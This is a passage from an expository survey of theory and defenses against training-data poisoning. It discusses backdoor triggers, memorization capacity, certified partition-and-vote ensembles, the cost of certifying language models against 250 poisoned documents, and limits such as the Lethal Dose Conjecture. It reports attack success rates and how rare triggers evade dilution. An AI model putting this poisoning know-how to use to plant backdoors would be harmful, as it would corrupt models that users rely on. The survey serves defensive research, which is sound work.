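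Consider a spam filter trained on 100 million messages, 250 of them poisoned. Suppose that a theorem limits its average error to 0.16%, which is √ε with σ and the constants set to 1. The protection for triggered messages depends on how common the trigger is:

| Share of ordinary messages with the trigger (p) | Limit on the error for triggered messages (r/p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 16% |
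| 0.1% | 160%, so no limit |
| 0.0001% | 160,000%, so no limit |
| 0 | no limit |

The theorem nearly rules out a backdoor triggered by a common word. But if the trigger appears in at most one message in a thousand, the filter could misclassify every triggered message without violating the guarantee.

More clean data can restore the guarantee as long as p is above zero. With the faster rate for strongly convex losses, r is about k/N, so r/p is about k/(pN). Since pN is the number of clean training examples that contain the trigger, the bound is roughly the ratio of poisons to those examples. If one message in a million contains the trigger, 100 million messages include about 100 such examples. The 250 poisons outnumber them, so the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A billion messages include about 1,000, and the bound falls to 25%. With the slower rate, √(k/N), the defender would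 need 4 quadrillion messages for the same 25%.

But the attacker chooses the trigger, and can use a random string that nobody has ever typed. Then p is zero, and the clean data contain no examples of the trigger, however much the developer collects. A model can behave perfectly on every ordinary input and still do what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. Such a model has zero excess risk, so even an ideal theorem with r = 0 would not exclude it. The condition in Sever's theorem would not exclude it either, because a model with the lowest possible clean loss is always at a critical point of that loss.

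### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures how much freedom the clean data leave the learner and proves that this freedom determines whether such a model exists, and so whether a backdoor is possible.

The analysis assumes two labels and a learner who picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. It also assumes that one of the available classifiers labels everything correctly. The attacker takes random examples with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change the correct label, and gives them the other label.

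The memorization capacity is the number of additional, unrelated things the learner could memorize without changing its predictions on clean data. Formally, it is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the learner can label in any combination. For every assignment of one label to each set, some available classifier must give those labels and still agree with the correct classifier on clean inputs with probability 1.

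A linear classifier for images multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If the corner pixel is black in every clean image, its brightness is zero, so its weight never affects a clean prediction. Poisoned images with a bright corner can push this weight to any value. In general, if the clean data occupy only s of the d available dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. Manoj and Blum also show that if d is large enough compared with s, and the clean data lie well away from the boundary between the classes, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

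The capacity can also be zero, for example when the clean data fill a convex region around the origin and the learner uses linear classifiers through the origin. Any change to the classifier then alters its output on some clean inputs, so an attacker can't add a backdoor without affecting clean data.

For the triggers available to the attacker, Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1, and that none can meet their definition of success if it is zero. When an attack is possible, a sufficient number of poisons is of the order of

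(V + log(1/δ)) / a

a is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The training-set size N doesn't appear, and the attack works however many clean examples the learner collects. Clean examples contain no information about the free directions, so the poisons alone determine how the learned classifier behaves there.

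This agrees with the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues measured, but it doesn't explain why they were as low as 250. For a large neural network, V is at least on the order of the parameter count, so the formula would require hundreds of millions of poisons even for their smallest model. The formula has to cover every learner that minimizes training errors, including one that always breaks ties against the attacker, and poisoning a model under ordinary training evidently takes far fewer. Generating text is also a different task from choosing between two labels. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the count need not grow with N than of how large it must be.

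A learner with a stricter goal may be able to notice the attack. Manoj and Blum study a trigger that changes inputs by no more than the margin, the distance between the clean examples and the boundary that separates them. If the learner requires the full margin, no linear classifier can fit both the clean examples and enough poisoned ones, so the learner can tell that something is wrong. But the proof assumes that a classifier can fit the clean data perfectly. In a real dataset with many mislabeled or ambiguous examples, 250 more that don't fit would hardly stand out.

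### How overall harm fades with dilution

Researchers can also measure average harm directly in language models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with various amounts of poison. The poisoned examples were conversations in which a rare character, repeated ten times, preceded either gibberish or a French translation. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one in the same way, and compared the perplexity of the two on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law,

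increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depended on the size of the model and the stage of training.

With a fixed poison count k, ε^a becomes (k/N)^a, so a hundred times as much data reduces the harm a hundredfold if a is 1 and tenfold if a is 0.5. But the similar gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted worked about equally well in larger datasets. Together, the results suggest that dilution protects a model's general quality without removing the backdoor.

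Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether their triggers worked, though, so no single experiment has shown both effects. They also used larger poisoned fractions than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold at very small fractions. In their theory, the exponent can fall toward zero as smaller models train, and when it is near zero, lowering the fraction would barely reduce the harm.

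Halder and colleagues' analysis helps explain how average harm can fade while local harm persists. In the simplest case, harm should be proportional to ε², because poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move barely raises it. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which led them to study a model in which rare examples carry much of the information and each example affects only one coordinate. Many clean examples per coordinate dilute the poison everywhere. When there are only a few, a single poison can ruin the estimate for the coordinate it lands on, and the average harm stays low only because the attacker hits so few coordinates. For one setting of the model, the exponent is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A backdoor is an extreme version of the second case, since there may be no clean examples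 of the trigger.

### What robust statistics does protect

Robust statistics is designed to protect averages and parameters, and it does, so it would be unfair to fault its theorems for not protecting anything else. If the defender's method satisfies the theorems' assumptions, an attacker who wants to ruin a spam filter for everyone gains almost nothing by placing 250 poisons among 100 million messages.

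Many users of data also care mainly about the overall picture. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their 2017 filtering method on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A standard two-dimensional summary of these data resembles a map of Europe, with people grouped by country of origin. A small number of corrupted points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. The filter also removed some genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so they were outliers by the filter's standard. Such removals are acceptable if the goal is a readable map, but not if the goal is to learn about those four people.

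Guarantees about parameters can stop some backdoors. If the clean loss is strongly convex, a small excess loss implies that the trained parameters are within about σ√ε/ξ of the ideal ones. In a linear classifier, a trigger that adds a vector of length t to the input can then change the score by at most about tσ√ε/ξ more than it would with the ideal parameters. If the number of poisons is fixed, this bound goes to zero as N grows, even if the trigger never appears in clean data.

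This guarantee requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, including directions that the clean data never use. In the image example, the weight on the black corner pixel doesn't affect the loss on clean images. The developer can add the missing curvature with a fixed penalty on large weights. The poisons' pull on the corner weight is proportional to k/N, so with enough clean data the penalty keeps the weight near zero. But a deep network's loss has many local minima, and a penalty of ordinary strength doesn't make it convex. Sever's theorem then no longer guarantees that the parameters are close to one ideal solution, and a backdoored network can be among the solutions it allows.

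## Certificates that assume a bounded count: partition and vote

Partition aggregation trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote of their answers. It works with any kind of model and gives a guarantee for the answer on a single input, which is what a backdoor attacker wants to control. The theorems of robust statistics don't give such a guarantee for deep networks.

### One poison, one vote

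In Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi build and use the ensemble as follows:

1. Choose the number of partitions, S.
2. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's content. For images, they add up the pixel values.
3. Divide the hash by S and put the example in the partition numbered by the remainder.
4. Train one model on each partition.
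5. To classify an input, run all S models and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, return whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

The hash prevents an attacker from moving clean examples between partitions. If the defender assigned examples by their position in the dataset instead, one inserted poison could shift every later example into a different partition and change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition before training and fix the random seed.

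Inserting or deleting one example changes the contents of one partition. The other S − 1 models train on the same data as before, so their votes don't change. An attacker who makes k insertions or deletions therefore changes at most k votes.

Suppose label A wins with a votes and label B comes second with b votes. A changed vote reduces A's lead over B by at most two, which happens when the vote moves from A to B, so after k changed votes the lead is at least a − b − 2k. If a − b is at least 2k + 1, A stays ahead of B and every other label, since none of the others started with more votes than B. For example, with 100 partitions and a vote of 70 to 20, the lead is 50 and the certificate covers 24 poisons.

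The proof assumes nothing about the poisons, the model or the input, so it also covers inputs that contain a trigger.

The lead can't exceed S, the value it reaches when all S models agree, so the certified radius can't exceed about S/2. A defender who wants to cover k poisons therefore needs at least 2k + 1 partitions, regardless of the training-set size N.

The guarantee fails if the partitions influence each other in some other way. Levine and Feizi noticed that an earlier training recipe rescaled pixel brightness using constants computed from the whole training set, even when a model trained on a small subset, and they corrected this. Language models have the same problem if the developer fits a tokenizer or a quality filter to all the text, because a poison could then affect every partition.

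### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Training examples | Partitions (S) | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of the test images |
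|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well on MNIST. With 3,000 partitions, each model learns from about 20 images and is right only half the time, but the models make different mistakes, so the vote is right 93% of the time. A certificate against 250 poisons is also possible on MNIST. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report that 1,200 partitions certify correct answers for 77% of the test digits against 300 changes to the training set.

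On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions raises the ceiling from 24 changes to 124, but the median falls from nine to five because the models become much less accurate. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images, so no number of changes meets the 50% standard. Each model then learns from about 50 images, as in the first MNIST row, but recognizing objects takes far more data than recognizing digits. Extra partitions still help on the easiest images. With 250 partitions, Wang and colleagues certify 13.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 changes, which 50 partitions can't do for any image.

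These figures assume the attacker can choose a new set of poisons for each test image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead calculate how many predictions a single set of poisons can change. This measures overall accuracy more realistically, but it may help less against a backdoor, because a few corrupted models can vote for the attacker's answer on every triggered input.

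Levine and Feizi get much stronger results against an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn visual features from the whole training set without its labels, and the defender only has to partition the labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, the vote is 89% accurate and half of the test images are safe against 392 changed labels. Each model still trains on only about 50 labels, but it starts from features the defender can trust. An attacker who inserts new examples could poison those features too.

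### Getting more out of the vote

The basic certificate has to assume that every poison lands on a model that was voting for the winner. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation relaxes this assumption by cutting the data into S × d pieces and giving each piece to d of S × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/S of the data, and each poison still reaches 1/S of the models. But the d models that receive a given piece usually disagree about the input, and the defender can check how they vote. A poison can reduce the winner's lead over a challenger by two for each of these models that votes for the winner, by one for each that votes for a third label, and by nothing for each that already votes for the challenger. The certificate adds up the damage from the k most harmful pieces.

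On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and d = 32, this raises the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy stays at about 70%. The defender has to train 1,600 models instead of 50.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the models that voted for neither of the top two labels. Suppose 45 of 100 models vote for "cat" and 35 for "dog", and the other 20 split among several labels with at most five votes each. The lead of ten certifies the prediction against four poisons. In a second round, each model votes for whichever of "cat" and "dog" it scored higher. If 12 of the other 20 scored "cat" higher, "cat" wins 57 to 43, and the lead of 14 certifies the prediction against six.

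The attacker now has other ways to win, such as eliminating "cat" in the first round or replacing "dog" with a stronger opponent. The certificate uses the route that needs the fewest poisons, which in this example is still the direct one. Run-offs require no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with S = 250, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models in about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

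The largest gain came from also training 32 models on each partition and averaging their scores before the vote. With 50 partitions, this certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models. But each poison can still change 1/S of the votes, so neither method raises the ceiling of about S/2.

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also limits the effect of poisoned examples. They certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who alters, deletes or inserts 100 training examples. They also proved that their bound on the number of poisoned examples cannot be raised without assumptions about how the models learn.

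With bagging, a defender can't train a model on every possible sample, so they estimate the vote from a limited number of models, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that these chances add up as a deployed system answers more queries. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, partition aggregation certifies over 46% of images against ten poisons, while bagging methods certify under 40%. The comparison is less clear-cut on MNIST, where partition aggregation with 1,200 partitions certifies 86.5% of images against 200 changes. That corresponds to 100 alterations, because Levine and Feizi count an altered example as two changes, and bagging certifies more images against 100 alterations. Chen and colleagues replace bagging's random samples with samples chosen by a hash, which limits how many models a poison can reach.

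All of these certificates assume that one poison is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker must change to flip each model's vote, then finds the smallest total that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10 with ten partitions, this method certified correctly classified images against a median of 219 changed labels, while the basic certificate could cover at most four. Increasing the number of partitions to 1,000 lowered the median to 173, because each model had less training data and its vote became easier to change.

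The S/2 ceiling therefore limits what a defender can prove without looking inside the models, which may tolerate much more poisoning. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain these results for infinitely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description, and their method covers only attackers who change labels, not those who insert new documents.

### Certifying a language model against 250 documents

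The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. To certify it against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 partitions. (Covering 250 rewritten documents, which count as 500 changes, would take 1,001.) Splitting 260 billion tokens 501 ways leaves about 519 million for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is compute-optimal for a model with about 26 million parameters, less than one-twentieth the size of the smallest model in the experiment.

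Every answer would require running all 501 models, but together they have about 13 billion parameters, so this would take roughly as much computation as running the original. Training them all would take about 1/501 of the computation used to train the original, because each small model processes only 1/501 of the tokens. The main problem is quality, because voting can cancel out scattered mistakes but can't supply an ability that none of the small models has. To train 501 full-size models on 260 billion tokens each, with no shared data, the developer would need about 130 trillion tokens, 501 full training runs, and enough hardware to run all 501 models for each answer.

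Even 501 partitions are enough only when all the models agree. Language models choose one token at a time, and many sentences have several good continuations. If 60% of the models choose one token and 20% choose another, the lead is 40% of the votes, and tolerating 250 poisons takes 1,253 partitions. Each model would then get about 208 million tokens, enough to train a model with roughly 10 million parameters. Models that small would probably agree less often, which would raise the required number of partitions further.

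### Fine-tuning many copies of one model

The approach is more practical when the developer starts from a pretrained model and partitions only the fine-tuning data, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) do in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. To teach an agent to choose the right tool for a request, they divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The whole ensemble took under two hours to train and deploy on a single GPU.

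The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how well one model does after fine-tuning on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to partitioning is unknown. The median certified radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data, so on at least half of the test requests, nearly all 500 models agreed. They define the radius as the smallest number of changes that could succeed, so a radius of 249 certifies against only 248 changes. With 500 partitions, the certificate can't cover 250 poisons, because 250 changed votes turn a unanimous result into a tie.

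Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the copies could share the computation in the earlier ones. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

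Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two kinds of guarantee. *Stability*, which Levine and Feizi's certificate provides for a single token, means that the poisons can't change the output. *Validity* means that they can't produce a particular harmful output, though they may change the wording. Developers often need only validity, since replacing "You should" with "To do this" is harmless.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, and nine choose "You", seven choose "To" and four choose "I". One poison can move a vote from "You" to "To" and produce a tie, so stability can't be certified against even one poison. To make a word with no votes win, an attacker needs at least six poisons, moving four votes from "You" and two from "To" so that both have five and the new word has six. The vote is therefore valid against five poisons. Ghitu and Wicker's new method, Targeted Partition Aggregation,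 certifies validity by making this calculation for any chosen word, reducing the leading options together until the target overtakes them. In the tool-use test, they counted every other valid tool call as harmful, so the radius of 249 guarantees against a switch to any of them.

For longer outputs, the models have to vote on each token before any of them can continue, and the output is only as stable as its least secure token. The models can instead vote on phrases of several tokens, which takes fewer rounds, but the votes may scatter across different wordings.

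The guarantees were much weaker when Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on people's preferences between helpful and harmless answers. They used 20 partitions, which can certify against at most nine poisons. Against nine, the basic vote certified the first token as stable for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. The text certified as stable averaged at most half a token, compared with about six tokens against a single poison. Validity certificates covered more prompts. For 26% to 55% of them, nine poisons provably couldn't force the first token of a chosen unsafe answer.

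The share rose above 92% with a certificate that covers 100 prompts together, under which the attacker must divide the same nine poisons among them. This guarantee is useful against widespread damage, but an attacker who needs to corrupt only one of those prompts can use all nine poisons on it.

All of these certificates depend on a trusted pretrained model. If that model has a backdoor, every copy inherits it, and all of them can vote for the attacker's answer. Hu and colleagues found that a pretraining backdoor can survive later training on clean data, so this gap is serious. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about a pretrained model that links images and text. Its image classifiers adapt to a new task from a few labeled examples, and it certifies 92% of answers on one benchmark against three poisons.

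Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting proof applies to a triggered prompt when the attacker has poisoned only the fine-tuning data, but the radii they report come from ordinary prompts, and the models' votes may be more divided on a prompt with an odd trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this beforehand, but the system could compute each answer's radius at run time and warn the user when it is small.

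### Protection beyond the certificate

In practice, partitioning can stop attacks much larger than the certificate allows. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. They pasted a black square onto some training images and relabeled them, then measured how often images with the square fooled the classifier. They tried a square of 16 by 16 pixels and one of a single pixel.

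| Trigger | Poisons | Attack success rate, one model | Attack success rate, 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large square | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Large square | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 16 partitions, a certificate can cover at most eight changes, but the vote almost completely stopped an attack with 3,843 poisons. It did little against 384 poisons that used the large square, which is an easier pattern to learn.

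Splitting a dataset at random leaves the poisoned fraction in each partition about the same as in the whole dataset. If an attack depended only on that fraction, each model would be as vulnerable as before and the vote wouldn't help. Partitioning helps because each model trains on fewer poisons and doesn't learn a general rule from them. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting" and note that the practical benefit of voting depends on it.

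The near-constant poison counts in language models therefore favor this defense. If a developer randomly split the pretraining data into three partitions, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 83 in each, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor at any model size. Three partitions might therefore stop this attack, although proving that it would fail takes 501. But Souly and colleagues tested only undefended single models, and an attacker who knew about the split could publish 750 documents instead. The number of documents needed would grow in proportion to the number of partitions, so having only a few partitions would give useful protection but be easy to overcome.

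Ghitu and Wicker's experiments with real attacks fit this explanation. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after the phrase "What do you think?" Depending on the model and subject, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 1 to 49 percentage points in single models, and by less than 6 points in ensembles of 20. About 10% of each partition was still poisoned. However, each ensemble model trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so lighter training may account for some of the improvement.

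### How many partitions a dataset can support

With a fixed number of partitions, the certified share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. This might look like a weakness, but a fixed-count attacker's share shrinks just as quickly. The table shows what happens with 501 partitions when all the models agree:

| Training-set size (N) | Poisons certified | Certified share of the data | Examples for each model |
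|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 5% | about 10 |
| 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | about 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 250 | 0.00025% | about 200,000 |

The guarantee against 250 poisons remains, and each model trains on more examples, so accuracy should improve. An attacker who always controls 0.1% of the data is much harder to defend against. The developer needs about two partitions for every poison, or 0.002 × N in total, so each model gets about 500 examples however large the dataset becomes.

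The difficulty is getting a dataset large enough to train 501 good models. Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiments show that even a large dataset can fall far short. They measured how often the classifier ranked the correct category first, and how often it ranked it in the top 100 of the 1,000 categories, which is much easier.

| Partitions (S) | First choice correct | Correct category in the top 100 |
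|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% |

With 16 partitions, each model trained on about 80,000 images, and the ensemble lost almost two-thirds of its top-1 accuracy. With 501 partitions, each model would train on about 2,600 images, or fewer than three per category.

Training time was less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of partitions grew, and training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model. But the time needed to classify the 50,000 test images rose from about 14 seconds to between 78 and 119, depending on the batch size.

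Voting corrected some of the individual models' mistakes. With 16 partitions, an individual model's first choice was right 10.9% of the time and the ensemble's was right 18.3% of the time. But the ensemble was highly accurate only when the individual models were fairly accurate too. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the number of partitions a dataset can support by dividing its size by the amount of data one model needs for acceptable accuracy. A developer can check whether a given amount is enough by training one model on that much data before training the whole ensemble.

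By this estimate, the number of partitions the data can support grows in proportion to N, and so does the largest number of poisons that the vote can certify. With enough data, the guarantee therefore covers an attacker who uses a fixed number of poisons, though a difficult task may require far more data than anyone has. Learners that need less data would reduce the amount needed. They may also be the main way to improve on partition aggregation, since Wang and Feizi note that the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a proposed limit on all poisoning defenses, implies that voting is nearly optimal when the models learn as efficiently as possible.

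## Limit theorems: how many poisons any learner can tolerate

A certificate describes one trained ensemble, while learning theorists ask how much poison the best possible learner could withstand. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that learning remains possible whenever the poison count k grows more slowly than the training-set size N. A fixed count meets this condition because it doesn't grow at all. Yet Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in increasingly large datasets with a near-constant count. The two results are compatible, for reasons that depend on which learner the theorem uses and how much clean data that learner needs.

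### Learning when the poison count grows slowly

Gao and colleagues use a standard theoretical model called PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. The training examples are independent draws from some distribution, and at least one classifier in a known family labels everything correctly. The family is learnable if, with enough examples, the learner's error almost certainly falls below any level we choose. The attacker knows which test input comes next and can replace up to k training examples with anything. The learner doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting, and must still classify most inputs correctly.

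Their simplest defense throws away nearly all the data. The learner picks √(N/k) examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that this sample contains any poison is at most

√(N/k) × k/N = √(k/N)

With 250 poisons among 100 million examples, a random sample of 632 examples is free of poison at least 99.8% of the time. If the dataset grows while the number of poisons stays at 250, the sample gets larger and the chance that it contains poison gets smaller. This works only if the attacker can't predict which examples will be sampled.

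Against an attacker who can predict it, Gao and colleagues use a version of Levine and Feizi's partition vote. Ignoring constant factors, they train √(N × k) models on √(N/k) examples each. In the same example, that means about 158,000 models with 632 examples each, and 250 poisons can reach at most 0.16% of the models. Levine and Feizi had to measure the winning leads on each dataset, whereas Gao and colleagues prove in advance that, with enough data, most leads will be large enough to certify.

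If each model needs a million examples, this recipe requires 250 trillion in total. It works for the proof because it shrinks both the models' own errors and the attacker's share of the votes to zero, but it is wasteful in practice. With 2,500 models, 250 poisons can affect at most 10% of the votes, and 2.5 billion examples are enough.

### What a constant fraction costs

Gao and colleagues also show that the condition on k is necessary. They place the data on two parallel circles, one above the origin and one below. Points on the upper circle have one label and points on the lower circle have the other, so a level plane separates the two classes. To make the learner misclassify a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane then fits every label. The learner cannot distinguish this poisoned data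 from clean data for which the tilted plane is correct.

A learner whose error on clean data goes to zero must eventually learn even a very short arc. An attacker who controls any constant fraction of the data, however small, can therefore fool it on almost every input. More data doesn't help, because the arc's share of the data stays the same.

A learner can escape this trap by giving up on fine detail. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that splits N examples, a fraction ε of them poisoned, into about 7εN partitions of 1/(7ε) examples each, trains a model on each partition, and takes a vote. In the example of the circles, there is only about one flipped example for every ten partitions, so most models are trained on no examples from the altered arc and vote for the right label. But if ε is constant, each model's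 training set stays the same size as N grows, so the error stops falling.

For tasks with two labels and a perfect classifier, Hanneke and colleagues show that this is the best possible trade, up to a constant. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee against a targeted attacker is proportional to Vε, where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility that Manoj and Blum also use. With the constants from the proofs, for the hardest distribution of data,

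the smaller of Vε/32 and 1% ≤ lowest guaranteed error ≤ 42Vε

(Hanneke and colleagues write η for the poisoned fraction and ε for the error.)

The upper limit takes three steps:

1. A known algorithm learns from n clean examples with an expected error of at most V/(n + 1). With 1/(7ε) examples, that is at most 7Vε.
2. If the average model errs on at most 7Vε of inputs, then more than a sixth of the models can be wrong on at most six times as many inputs, or 42Vε.
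3. The poisons reach at most another sixth of the models. On all remaining inputs, at most a third of the votes are wrong, so the majority is right.

The lower limit comes from rare inputs. Hanneke and colleagues take V points that the classifiers can label in every combination, and give all but one of them a probability of ε/2 each. Each of these rare points appears about εN/2 times in the training data, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy, and the other points contain no information about its label. Together the rare points make up (V − 1)ε/2 of all inputs.

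For an attacker with a fixed number of poisons k among N examples, the upper limit becomes 42Vk/N. With 250 poisons and V = 10, it is 10.5% for a million examples and about 0.1% for 100 million. With V = 1,000, it exceeds 100% for a million examples, so it guarantees nothing, and it is 10.5% for 100 million. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 1,300, so they are much better for describing how tolerance scales than for predicting how much poison a particular system can tolerate.

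Real data contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, so usually no classifier is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times OPT, the error of the best classifier, plus a multiple of Vε. They also prove that, for any deterministic learner, an attacker can in some cases force an error of twice OPT. But the proof requires more than about √N poisons, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with 250 poisons in a large dataset.

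### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The dimension V describes the worst case for a whole family of classifiers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for each input separately. An input's sample requirement n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets the right answer on that input with a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that no learner trained on N possibly poisoned examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisons. More precisely, they conjecture that for every learner, some attack makes at most a constant times N/n changes on average and leaves the learner no more likely to be right than a random guess.

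The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. The conjecture covers only learners whose answers depend on their training data. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude a program that always answers "cat", which needs no examples and gives the same answer however its data is poisoned. In one task, they require that swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps them in the learner's answers.

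Their general argument compares two distributions of data that require different answers on the same input. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A standard lemma shows that we can draw examples in pairs, one from each distribution, so that the two differ only with probability δ.

Suppose first that the data are clean. With n examples, all n pairs match with probability at least 1 − nδ, and when they match, the learner sees the same data under both distributions and gives the same answer. It therefore needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to distinguish the two distributions reliably.

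Suppose an attacker replaces each of N examples with its partner from the other distribution. Only δN examples change on average, but the resulting data has exactly the same distribution as clean data from the other distribution. Any learner that would answer correctly on that clean data therefore answers wrongly here. If δ is 0.001, a reliable answer takes at least on the order of 1,000 examples, and an attacker can prevent a reliable answer by replacing one example in 1,000.

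Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a task that requires pure memorization. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs with unrelated labels, and ten possible labels. A learner can only guess the label of an input it hasn't seen, so it needs about 2,200 examples to get a particular input right 90% of the time. In a training set of one million, that input appears about 1,000 times, and the attacker can delete every copy. Those 1,000 deletions are about 2.2 times N/n, and the ratio stays the same with more inputs. An attacker who can't delete examples could insert about 1,000 copies with a wrong label, which would leave the learner no way to choose between the two labels.

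They also prove it for a very easy task, in which the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match each group with its label. With 100 groups, n is on the order of 100, and swapping the labels of two groups changes 2% of the data.

A third proof compares two distributions in a task where the examples of each label form a bell-shaped cloud. Suppose there are ten labels, and shifting one cloud just far enough to change the right answer gives a δ of 0.1. A learner then needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and an attacker can defeat it by changing about 1% of the data.

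The conjecture remains unproved for tasks in general, and the comparison alone can't settle it. The comparison shows that a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples, but not that this many are enough, and with noisy labels they may be far too few. Suppose 51% of the labels for an input are right and 49% are wrong. A learner that counts labels needs about 4,100 of them to find the right answer 90% of the time, so with a million examples N/n is about 240. But the right label then leads by 20,000, and the attacker has to change about 10,000 labels to erase the lead. That is 41 times N/n, and the ratio grows without limit as the noise approaches 50%. The conjecture therefore can't hold with a single constant for every noisy task. It is more plausible for tasks where a few relevant examples determine the answer.

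### Better defenses from learners that need less data

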